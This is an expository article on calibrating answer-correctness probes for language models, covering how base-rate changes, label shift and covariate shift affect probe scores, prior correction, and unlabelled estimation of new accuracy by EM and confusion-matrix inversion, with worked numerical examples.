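# Base Rates and the Calibration of Answer-Correctness Probes

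## What a correctness probe is and what its probabilities mean

A correctness probe is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a language model's answer to a question is right. It takes as input the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes between receiving a question and producing a reply. Researchers became interested in such probes because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and the confidence they report when asked tends to be too high. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) attached an extra output to language models at the AI company Anthropic and trained it to predict whether the model would answer a given question correctly. Most later researchers leave the model unchanged and fit a much simpler classifier to saved activations.

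### Building a probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation vector for the token, a list of numbers that serves as input to the next layer. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 40 layers and activation vectors of 5,120 numbers.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built a probe for this model along fairly standard lines. They put about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, to the model and let it reason and answer. A second language model graded the answers, and the researchers audited 700 samples by hand to see whether the grader was reliable. For each answer they saved one activation vector, from layer 24, at the last token before the answer begins. Then they fitted a logistic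 regression to the grades:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w contains one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant added to every score. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then maps the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 0.85 becomes 0.70 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88. Fitting searches for the w and b that make the recorded grades as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

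Each step in building a probe involves choices. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), a short answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer or an accepted alias after both are normalised. A model grader may well be more lenient, which would give the same answers a higher accuracy rate. To choose a layer, researchers commonly fit a separate probe at each one and keep the best, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does using cross-validation.

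A probe's performance can depend strongly on which token its activations come from. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on activations from an evaluation token appended after the answer did worse when tested on activations from the token that ends the text, even with the same question set. On a small Gemma model, the best probe's AUROC (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.81 to 0.70. On a small Qwen model, a probe that had reached 0.79 showed no significant signal. Measuring the effect of new questions therefore requires keeping the token position fixed.

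Some probes produce a score rather than a probability. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) average the activations separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, then take the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. A question's score is its position along that direction, which can be any number, positive or negative. The method needs very little data (160 examples gave robust performance), but turning its scores into probabilities takes a further fitting step.

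### Before the answer, after it, and statements nobody asked about

The probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reads the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Other probes, such as the one in Lu (2026), *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, read the end of a finished answer. A probe that reads only the question can only estimate how often the model gets that question right, while one that reads the finished answer can estimate how likely that particular answer is to be right.

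Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the ideal score before an answer can differ a good deal from the ideal score after it. If a model gets a question right on three tries out of five, the ideal score before each answer is 0.6, and the ideal score afterwards is 1 for the three right answers and 0 for the two wrong ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call agreement with the ideal score before the answer "capability calibration" and agreement with the one after it "response calibration". The probe of Xi and colleagues falls between the two cases because it runs after the reasoning ends and before the answer begins.

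Correctness probes are closely related to probes of whether a statement is true. *Not One Belief* (2026) traces the latter to Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a classifier on activations for true and false statements, and to Marks and Tegmark, who found linear structure separating the two. A probe trained for one task can sometimes be used for the other. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements gave usable probabilities for answers to questions. But the two kinds of probe have different training data, which affects their probabilities. Whoever assembles a set of statements decides how many are false, whereas the share of right answers in a correctness probe's training set is usually just the model's accuracy on the questions. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a way to fix that share at exactly half, by pairing one correct answer with one incorrect answer for every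 question.

### Base rate, calibration and ranking

That share is the base rate, the number of correct answers in a set divided by the total number of answers. It was 0.735 in the training data of Xi and colleagues. A base rate depends on both the model and the question set. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, gave Qwen3-4B the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The model solved 71.6% of them in English and 14.5% in Swahili. The source base rate is the one in the probe's training data, and the target base rate is the one in the set the probe is later applied to.

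Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In symbols, a probe is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer correct | score = p) = p for every p,

so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, 30% of those scored 0.3, and so on. A reliability diagram makes this visible. It groups answers with similar scores into bins and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated probe gives points on the diagonal; points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high.

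The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the gap between average score and observed accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |average score in bin − accuracy in bin|

Suppose 60 answers have an average score of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while another 40 have an average score of 0.4 and 45% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Xi and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so their figures are not comparable to the last decimal.

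The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the probe's output and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An output of 0.8 contributes 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. A probe that reads only the question cannot reach zero if the model's answers vary. For the question above that the model gets right three times in five, even the ideal output of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24 against single answers. Yang and colleagues prove that this remaining error equals the variance of the model's correctness.

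AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, as does any other transformation that preserves their order, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration.

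Paganelli and colleagues use a small example to show how these measures differ. Half the questions in a set are easy, and the model answers each correctly with probability 0.75. The other half are hard, and the model answers each correctly with probability 0.25. Three imaginary probes score the questions as follows.

| Probe | Score, easy | Score, hard | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
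| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |
| Overconfident | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Well specified | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.188 |

The overconfident probe ranks answers as well as the well-specified one, but a quarter of the answers it marks as certain are wrong. The constant probe has a perfect ECE but cannot tell one question from another. These two probes have the same Brier score, although they fail in opposite ways. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the calibration of real neural network classifiers can also get worse while they make fewer classification errors.

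A probe can raise its AUROC across many questions by recognising which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also compares right and wrong answers to the same question, where recognising difficulty doesn't help. On this comparison, the Qwen3-14B probe of Xi and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.650, well below its overall figures. A score of 0.8 from this probe therefore mostly indicates that the model tends to get this kind of question right, and only weakly that the answer is better than the model's other attempts.

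### What the probabilities are for

A ranking is enough for some purposes, such as sending the lowest-scoring fifth of answers to a human reviewer. Other decisions need accurate probabilities. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.8. If answers the probe scores slightly above 0.8 are right only half the time, each one loses 1.5 points on average, and this error can't be detected from the order of the scores alone.

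Choosing between models demands more, because it compares numbers from different probes, and those numbers have to be on the same scale. Paganelli and colleagues send each question to the model with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the probe's estimate that the model will succeed, c is the cost of running it and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ = 0.1, a small model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.25, and a large one has p = 0.85 and c = 1. The small model is chosen, by 0.775 to 0.75. If its true chance of success is 0.60 and the large model's estimate is accurate, that choice is a mistake, even if each probe ranks its own model's questions perfectly.

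A probe's output might also serve as a measure of a model's credence, the philosophical term for degree of belief in a proposition. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the probabilities built into a language model concern the next token, not how strongly the model believes something. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets conditions for treating a probe's output as a credence. These include accuracy under a strictly proper scoring rule (a rule, such as the Brier score, that rewards stating one's true probability) and uniformity, which requires the same decoding method to work across subject areas. A probe whose scores needed a new correction for each subject would seem to conflict with uniformity, even if its direction w stayed the same.

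There is also some doubt about what such a score tracks. Lu asked models to judge their own answers and selected cases where the judgement was confident but wrong. In all eight comparisons, a direction fitted to correctness alone and transferred between mathematics and film trivia tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Because these cases were selected, they are little evidence of how often the model's judgement conflicts with correctness. Still, they suggest that a correctness probe partly picks up the model's own verdict, which would make it more useful for finding the model's beliefs than its errors.

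### From 70% to 30%

All three uses rely on a score of 0.8 meaning the same thing on any set of questions. To test this assumption, suppose a model answers 70% of a set of trivia questions correctly. Researchers fit a probe to its graded answers and confirm on fresh questions from the same set that the scores are well calibrated. Then they apply the probe, with w and b unchanged, to questions about more obscure facts, of which the model answers only 30% correctly. Nobody has graded the new answers, so the researchers don't know that accuracy is 30%.

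The numbers are realistic. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, 72.9% of Qwen3-14B's answers were correct on the TriviaQA test set and 26.7% on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about people, places and other named things.

When accuracy drops, whether a probe's probabilities stay calibrated depends partly on how well the probe separates right from wrong answers. A probe that found nothing useful in the activations would have learned only the average and would give every answer 0.7, which is 40 percentage points too high on the new set. A probe that separated right from wrong answers perfectly in both sets would output 1 and 0 and stay calibrated at any base rate. For actual probes, which lie between these extremes, calibration also depends on why accuracy dropped. If the cause is label shift, right and wrong answers each look as they did before and only their proportions have changed,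 so the old scores are too high. If the cause is covariate shift, different activations turn up but each still carries the same chance of a right answer, so the old scores remain correct.

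## How the training accuracy enters the probe's scores

A calibrated score depends on the evidence in an answer's activation and on the share of training answers that were correct. Separating the two with Bayes' rule shows which part of a score goes out of date when accuracy changes, and under what conditions.

### The base rate in the intercept

Let π be the source base rate, with h the activation and y the grade (1 or 0) as before. By Bayes' rule,

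P(y = 1 | h) = π · p(h | y = 1) / p(h)

P(y = 0 | h) = (1 − π) · p(h | y = 0) / p(h)

Here p(h | y = 1) is the density of h among correct answers, roughly how common that activation is among them, and p(h) is its density among all answers. Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes p(h), and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(y = 1 | h) / P(y = 0 | h)] = ln [p(h | y = 1) / p(h | y = 0)] + ln [π / (1 − π)]

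The left side is the log-odds of correctness. On the right, the log likelihood ratio compares how common the activation is among correct answers with how common it is among incorrect ones, regardless of how many answers are correct. The base-rate term is the same for every answer. It is 0.847 at a base rate of 70%, 0 at 50% and −0.847 at 30%.

A logistic probe computes its log-odds as w·h + b, so the base-rate term goes into the intercept b. This holds exactly if the activations of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves with different centres and the same spread. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, uses this case for simulations because logistic regression then finds the true probabilities. Suppose the activation is a single number, centred on 1 for correct answers and on −1 for incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The log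 likelihood ratio is then 2h. Training at 70% accuracy gives the probe σ(2h + 0.85), and training at 30% gives σ(2h − 0.85). An activation of 0 is no evidence either way, and the two probes score it 0.70 and 0.30.

Real activations have thousands of entries and needn't follow bell curves, but the training accuracy still enters through b. For any w, the best-fitting b makes the average score on the training data equal the share of correct answers there, provided the penalty on large weights doesn't apply to b. Xi and colleagues' trivia answers were 73.5% correct, so a probe fitted to them this way would average 0.735 on them even if its direction were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Class weights or resampling would give the probe a different base rate.

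### Label shift and covariate shift

Let q and Q stand for densities and probabilities in the target set, and π′ for its base rate. Label shift means that

q(h | y = 1) = p(h | y = 1) and q(h | y = 0) = p(h | y = 0), while π′ ≠ π.

Covariate shift means that

Q(y = 1 | h) = P(y = 1 | h) for every h, while q(h) ≠ p(h).

In medicine, an outbreak can cause label shift, because the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) uses this example. Covariate shift can occur between a general practice and a specialist heart centre. The centre sees more high-risk patients, but two patients with the same risk factors may well have the same risk in both places.

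When the base rate changes, the two conditions are incompatible, apart from the limiting case in which activations separate right from wrong answers perfectly. Tasche rewrites covariate shift in terms of densities:

[π / (1 − π)] · p(h | y = 1) / p(h | y = 0) = [π′ / (1 − π′)] · q(h | y = 1) / q(h | y = 0)

If accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, the odds that multiply the likelihood ratio shrink by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. The two sides stay equal only if the likelihood ratio of every activation grows by the same factor, but under label shift the likelihood ratio doesn't change.

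### Correcting the scores from 70% to 30%

Under label shift only the base-rate term is out of date, so the correction replaces it:

corrected log-odds = old log-odds − ln [π / (1 − π)] + ln [π′ / (1 − π′)]

When accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, prior correction adds 2 × ln(3/7) = −1.695 to the log-odds of every answer's score. An old score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.197, so its corrected log-odds are 0.503, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.62.

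| Old score | Old log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 1.250 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.503 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.847 | −0.847 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.000 | −1.695 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | −2.197 | −3.892 | 0.02 |

A score of 0.7 means the activation provided no evidence either way, so its corrected value is the new base rate. The correction can greatly affect decisions. In the earlier example, where answering is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.8, the uncorrected score must now exceed 0.956.

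The same correction can be written without logarithms. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiply each class's old probability by the ratio of its new to its old base rate and rescale the results to sum to 1:

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proves an equivalent formula for two classes. He points out that it relaxes one of the most basic assumptions of machine learning, that training and test data come from the same population. The formula instead assumes that only the base rate has changed.

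Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes, then drew test sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of cases. With the true base rate supplied, the share of cases classified correctly rose from 90.1% to 94.0% at the 10% end and from 88.5% to 92.0% at the 90% end. The correction assumes label shift, which was guaranteed here because the researchers selected test cases by class alone. The experiment is good evidence that the correction works under label shift, but it can't show how often real data meet that assumption.

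Prior correction also carries over any error already in the scores. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, show that the error stays the same size in log-odds but can grow or shrink in probability. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 where the true chance on the old questions was 0.90. After the shift to 30%, the corrected score is 0.78 and the true chance is 0.62, so the error has grown from 5 percentage points to 15.

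Prior correction adds the same number to every log-odds, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't affect AUROC. Label shift doesn't affect AUROC either, because AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among right answers and among wrong ones.

A new threshold can repair a probe's decisions even if the probe no longer ranks cases well. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of video-language models to decide whether they have seen enough of a video to answer. On an outside benchmark, the probe was right 13.8% of the time at its old threshold and 86.8% of the time at one chosen on the new data. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the old threshold put nearly every case in one class and the new threshold put nearly every case in the other. In that case, the improvement would not show that the probe could still rank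 cases.

### How far the average score follows accuracy

Without any correction, a probe's average score still moves when accuracy changes, because right and wrong answers have different scores. Let m₁ be the mean score of correct answers and m₀ the mean score of incorrect ones. The difference D = m₁ − m₀ is the discrimination slope. Under label shift m₁ and m₀ stay the same, and only their weights change:

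source mean = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀ = π

target mean = π′m₁ + (1 − π′)m₀ = π + (π′ − π)D

The source mean equals π because the probe was calibrated there. Subtracting the new accuracy π′ from the target mean gives the average error:

mean score − accuracy = (π − π′)(1 − D)

When accuracy changes, the mean score moves a fraction D of the way to the new accuracy. If accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, the mean score of a probe with D = 0.3 falls from 0.70 to 0.58, which is 28 percentage points too high. With D = 0.6, it falls to 0.46, which is 16 points too high. A sharper probe's mean score moves closer to the new accuracy because replacing a right answer with a wrong one lowers it by more.

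For a calibrated probe, D also has a simple relation to the spread of the scores. Of the answers scored p, a share p are correct, so the mean score of correct answers is E[p²]/π, where E stands for the average over all source answers. By the same reasoning the mean score of incorrect answers is (π − E[p²])/(1 − π). Subtracting one from the other gives

D = (E[p²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)) = Var(score) / (π(1 − π))

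The denominator is the variance of the grades, so D is the share of that variance that the scores explain. The statistician Tjur called it the coefficient of discrimination. It equals the average of two formulas for R², the usual measure of explained variance in regression, according to the statistics website Statistical Horizons. The Brier score on the source data is the unexplained variance, π(1 − π)(1 − D). At 70% accuracy, a calibrated probe with D = 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.147, and one with D = 0.6 has 0.084. Researchers who know the source Brier score can therefore predict the average error under label shift before they see any new questions.

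D can be low even for an ideal probe. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the well-specified probe gave scores of 0.75 and 0.25, and its D is only 0.25 because the model's answers to each question vary. The overconfident probe, with scores of 1 and 0, has a D of 0.5, but the variance formula would give 1, so the formula is safe to use only on calibrated scores.

A similar bias appears when one language model grades another's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share 0.3 + 0.6θ of all answers. This share is 48% when the true accuracy is 30%, and it overstates the true accuracy whenever that is below 75%. The slope of 0.6 is the judge's D, with accept and reject as the only two scores. For a calibrated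 probe, the bias disappears when the accuracy equals the source base rate.

### When the old scores are still right

If a probe gives the correct probability that an answer is right for each activation, its mean score under covariate shift falls all the way to the new accuracy. For example, a probe with only two possible scores might give 0.9 to 750 of 1,000 trivia answers and 0.1 to the other 250. If the probe is calibrated, 675 + 25 = 700 of the answers are right. The table compares two ways that number could fall to 300.

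| | Source (70% right) | Label shift (30% right) | Covariate shift (30% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 0.9 | 750 | 464 | 250 |
| Share of these that are right | 90% | 62% | 90% |
| Answers scored 0.1 | 250 | 536 | 750 |
| Share of these that are right | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Mean score | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Mean score of right answers | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Mean score of wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
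| Mean score after prior correction | – | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The last row shows the effect of prior correction under covariate shift, where its assumption is false. The scores already average 0.30, and subtracting 1.695 from their log-odds lowers the average to 0.17. Even with the new accuracy known exactly, the correction makes a perfectly calibrated probe's scores 13 points too low on average.

Under covariate shift, the mean score has to equal accuracy, so accuracy can fall to 30% only if many answers score below 0.3. If the probe never gives a score below 0.4 on either set, covariate shift can't explain the fall.

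AUROC, which measures discrimination, also responds differently to the two kinds of shift. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, simulated medical prediction models in settings where the outcome was rare or common. When only the share of sick patients changed, discrimination stayed the same and calibration got worse. When only the patients' risk factors changed, discrimination changed and calibration stayed the same. But a stable AUROC doesn't rule out covariate shift. In the two-score example, AUROC is 0.86 in all three columns because the covariate-shift column happens to mirror the source. If covariate shift had brought accuracy to 50% instead, AUROC would have been 0.90.

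### Which shift is more plausible for correctness

Van Amsterdam's rule of thumb is to ask which way causation runs. A disease causes its symptoms, so when a model predicts disease from symptoms, the natural change between settings is in how common the disease is, which is label shift. A patient's age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack, so when a model predicts heart attacks from them, the natural change is in the mix of patients, which is covariate shift. Flores and colleagues likewise argue that label shift makes little sense in weather forecasting, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain.

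By this rule, a probe that reads activations before the answer is like a weather forecast, because the activations help determine whether the answer is right. Harder questions may produce more of the activations associated with not knowing the answer, each with about the same low chance of a right answer as before. The trivia set also had some obscure questions, from which the probe learned how often such activations lead to right answers. On this account, the old scores need no correction.

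The case for label shift is weaker. Saerens and colleagues call its assumption natural when researchers choose training examples by class rather than by features. Here, that would mean randomly deleting right answers from the graded trivia set until only 30% of the remaining answers were right, which is not how anyone obtains a set of harder questions.

Label shift and covariate shift differ mainly in what they imply about the scores of new mistakes, and which one fits better depends on the questions. In the two-score example, a quarter of the wrong trivia answers have a score of 0.9. Under label shift, the same share of wrong answers on the harder set have that score. Under covariate shift, the share drops to 25 in 700, or under 4%, because nearly all the additional mistakes have low scores. Questions about obscure people probably resemble the covariate case, since the model mostly lacks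 the fact and its activations may reflect that. Questions written to exploit popular misconceptions would produce many more wrong answers with high scores.

Lee and colleagues assume that a judge accepts the same share of right answers, and the same share of wrong ones, on every dataset, which is close to assuming label shift. They justify this by the common practice of using the same judge and prompt throughout, but allow that length and style may affect its verdicts. The analogous argument for probes isn't convincing, because fixing w and b only ensures that the same activation always gets the same score, and wrong answers to harder questions may have different activations.

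The causal rule isn't decisive either. Van Amsterdam tested it on a published review of cardiovascular models and found, as predicted, that discrimination varied more for models of future outcomes than for diagnostic ones, but only 11 of the 342 models in that comparison were diagnostic. The rule also has a third case, in which features and outcome share a common cause. His example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, since smoking causes both. Correctness could work the same way, with exposure to a fact in training as the common cause. Exposure makes a right answer more likely, and it may separately leave a trace of familiarity in the activations. If the new questions involve a different mix of well-learned and half-learned facts, neither label shift nor covariate shift has to hold.

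### When both relations change

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study this situation in general form. The data consist of hidden groups u, the relation between features and outcome differs from group to group, and only the sizes of the groups change. In the notation used here,

Q(y = 1 | h) = Σ P(y = 1 | h, u) · Q(u | h), summed over the groups.

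Suppose that answers the probe scores at 0.9 are right 95% of the time when the subject is well known and 55% of the time when it is obscure. In the trivia set, seven of every eight such answers are about well-known subjects, so 90% of them are right. In the new set, half are about well-known subjects, so 75% are right. The original score of 0.9 is then 15 points too high, and prior correction lowers it to 0.62, which is 13 points too low.

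In this setting, assuming either pure shift generally leaves an error, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive formulas for its size. Even unlimited data would not remove the error, because the assumption is wrong. Their method can recover the right probabilities from unlabelled target data, but only if the source data include extra variables that are informative about the hidden groups. For a correctness probe, such a variable might be the question's subject or the popularity of its topic.

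Some changes alter the chance of a right answer without any hidden groups. If a model lacks the answer and guesses at random, it will be right half the time on true-or-false questions and a quarter of the time with four options, but almost never when it has to write the answer itself. An activation that indicates the model lacks the answer would therefore need a different score for each of the three formats. Accuracy also falls if researchers replace a lenient grader with one that requires an exact match, but the probe's mean score stays the same because the questions, answers and activations are identical.

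A logistic probe can also become miscalibrated because it reduces thousands of numbers to a single score. Answers with quite different activations can share a score of 0.8, some with a 0.9 chance of being right and others with a 0.7 chance. If the second kind becomes more common, 0.8 is too high on average, even though the chance for each activation hasn't changed. Under covariate shift in the activations, scores are therefore sure to stay calibrated only if the probe is right for each activation and not just on average. Under label shift in the activations, prior correction works on any probe that was calibrated on the source data, because the scores of right answers keep their distribution and so do the scores of wrong answers.

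### What each case predicts for the mean score

When accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, the mean score of a probe calibrated on the source data depends on the kind of change.

| What changed | Mean score if D = 0.3 | Mean score if D = 0.6 | Accuracy of answers scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.58 | 0.46 | 62% |
| Covariate shift | 0.30 | 0.30 | 90% |
| Stricter grading only | 0.70 | 0.70 | Depends on which answers fail |
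| Mix of hidden groups | No fixed value | No fixed value | No fixed value |

The covariate-shift row assumes a probe that is right for each activation. To compare studies with different accuracies, it helps to compute the fraction of the fall that the scores have followed:

(π − target mean) / (π − π′)

This fraction is D under label shift, 1 under covariate shift and 0 if the activations haven't changed. A value between D and 1 suggests a mixture. A value below D means the scores are too high by more than label shift can explain, so prior correction would leave them too high on average. The comparison is not very informative if the change in accuracy is small, because sampling error then dominates the ratio, or if D is close to 1, because the values expected under label shift and covariate shift are then nearly equal.

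A fraction equal to D doesn't prove label shift, since a mixture could produce the same average. Graded target answers allow a stricter test. Under label shift, the mean score of right answers and the mean score of wrong answers should each be the same as before. In the two-score example, these means stay at 0.87 and 0.30 under label shift but fall to 0.70 and 0.13 under covariate shift.

Prior correction can be valid even if this test fails. Tasche shows that it needs only the likelihood ratio of each activation to stay the same, a weaker condition he calls "invariant density ratio". Certain activations could become more common among both right and wrong answers, as long as they did so by the same factor in each group. The most direct check is therefore to apply the correction and see whether the corrected scores match observed accuracy bin by bin. All of these comparisons require the target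 accuracy, and *Have I Seen Enough?* notes that someone deploying a probe may not know it.

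## Estimating the new accuracy without labels

Prior correction requires the target base rate. Under label shift, researchers can estimate it from the scores of ungraded answers alone. Those scores are a mixture of two known distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and the accuracy is the share of scores that come from the right-answer distribution.

For example, a probe might give only two scores, 0.9 to 60% of the answers to its source questions and 0.4 to the other 40%. If it is calibrated at both scores, 70% of the answers are right. Of the right answers, 77.1% score 0.9 (0.54 out of 0.70), as do 20% of the wrong ones (0.06 out of 0.30). If label shift lowers the accuracy to 30%, the share of answers scored 0.9 becomes 0.3 × 0.771 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.371. Without grades, researchers see only that 37.1% of the new answers score 0.9 and 62.9% score 0.4.

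### EM prior estimation

Saerens and colleagues published a way to find the new base rate in the same paper as their correction formula. It uses expectation-maximisation, or EM, a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the grades. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the source base rate as the first estimate of the target base rate.
2. Apply prior correction to every new score, using the current estimate.
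3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

If q is the current estimate, π the source base rate and p the score of each of n new answers, one round computes

new q = (1/n) Σ p(q/π) / [p(q/π) + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − π)]

The first round leaves the scores unchanged because q still equals π, so its result is the raw mean score, 0.371 × 0.9 + 0.629 × 0.4 = 0.586. This probe has a discrimination slope of 0.286, so the raw mean has moved only 28.6% of the way from 0.70 to 0.30. Later rounds move the estimate the rest of the way.

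| Round | Base rate used | 0.9 becomes | 0.4 becomes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.845 | 0.288 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.495 | 0.791 | 0.219 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.745 | 0.178 | 0.389 |
| 10 | 0.314 | 0.638 | 0.116 | 0.310 |
| Limit | 0.300 | 0.623 | 0.109 | 0.300 |

The estimate settles at 0.300 because the corrected scores are calibrated at that value, and the mean of calibrated scores equals the accuracy. Near the limit, each round removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the discrimination slope of the corrected scores, which is 0.29 in this example. A weak probe has a smaller slope, so its estimate takes more rounds to converge.

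EM searches for the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Apart from a constant, the quantity it maximises is

Σ ln [q · p/π + (1 − q)(1 − p)/(1 − π)]

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this function is concave in q. EM therefore can't get stuck at a wrong local maximum, and any standard convex optimiser will find the same answer.

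However, the maximum can lie at an accuracy of 0 or 1. In the two-score example, label shift limits the share of 0.9 scores to between 20% (every answer wrong) and 77.1% (every answer right). If the observed share is 15%, below this range, EM's estimate of the accuracy moves towards zero. Tasche's general condition for a solution strictly between 0 and 1 is that the likelihood ratio and its inverse both average more than 1 on the new data.

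An early application used logistic regression, as most correctness probes do. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities May Significantly Improve Classification Accuracy*, Latinne and colleagues (2001) report that the procedure raised the classification rate by 5.8% in the automatic labelling of maps from remote-sensing data. This gain in correct decisions does not establish that the adjusted probabilities were calibrated.

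### Inverting the confusion matrix

Another method, which Tasche traces back at least to the 1960s, needs no iteration. It turns the probe into a yes-or-no classifier, for example by accepting every answer that scores above 0.5. A confusion matrix records how often the classifier accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, measured on graded source answers. Under label shift both rates carry over to the new questions, so

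share accepted = accuracy × (acceptance rate of right answers) + (1 − accuracy) × (acceptance rate of wrong answers)

Solving for the accuracy gives

accuracy = (share accepted − rate for wrong answers) / (rate for right answers − rate for wrong answers)

For the two-score probe, the estimated accuracy is (0.371 − 0.2) / (0.771 − 0.2) = 0.300. With more than two classes, the same calculation requires inverting a matrix. Black-box shift estimation is a version that solves for the ratio of each class's new base rate to its old one.

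A "soft" variant replaces acceptance rates with mean scores. The mean score is 0.786 for right source answers, 0.5 for wrong ones, and 0.586 for the new answers. The estimated accuracy is therefore (0.586 − 0.5) / (0.786 − 0.5) = 0.300. The denominator is the discrimination slope. A weak probe has a small slope, and dividing by it magnifies sampling error in the mean, so the estimate is noisy.

Inversion can also produce impossible class proportions. Sipka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes but happens to assign every new case to one of them. Inversion then estimates the proportions as 4/3 and −1/3. They instead consider only proportions between 0 and 1 and choose the ones that make the observed decisions most probable. On image datasets with many similar categories, this method did better than EM with recalibrated scores in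 most cases.

### Why EM needs calibrated source scores

Matrix inversion works even if the scores are badly calibrated, since it relies only on rates measured from graded answers. But EM calculates each answer's likelihood ratio from the score itself, dividing the odds p/(1 − p) by the source odds π/(1 − π), so badly calibrated scores produce wrong likelihood ratios.

The two-score example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the probe separates answers exactly as before, but its scores are distorted. In the overconfident version, every log-odds is twice the correct value, and in the underconfident version, it is half. The true accuracy on the new questions is still 30%, and π is the mean of the distorted scores on the source questions.

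| Source scores | High score | Low score | π | EM estimate | Matrix inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Overconfident | 0.988 | 0.308 | 0.716 | 0.431 | 0.300 |
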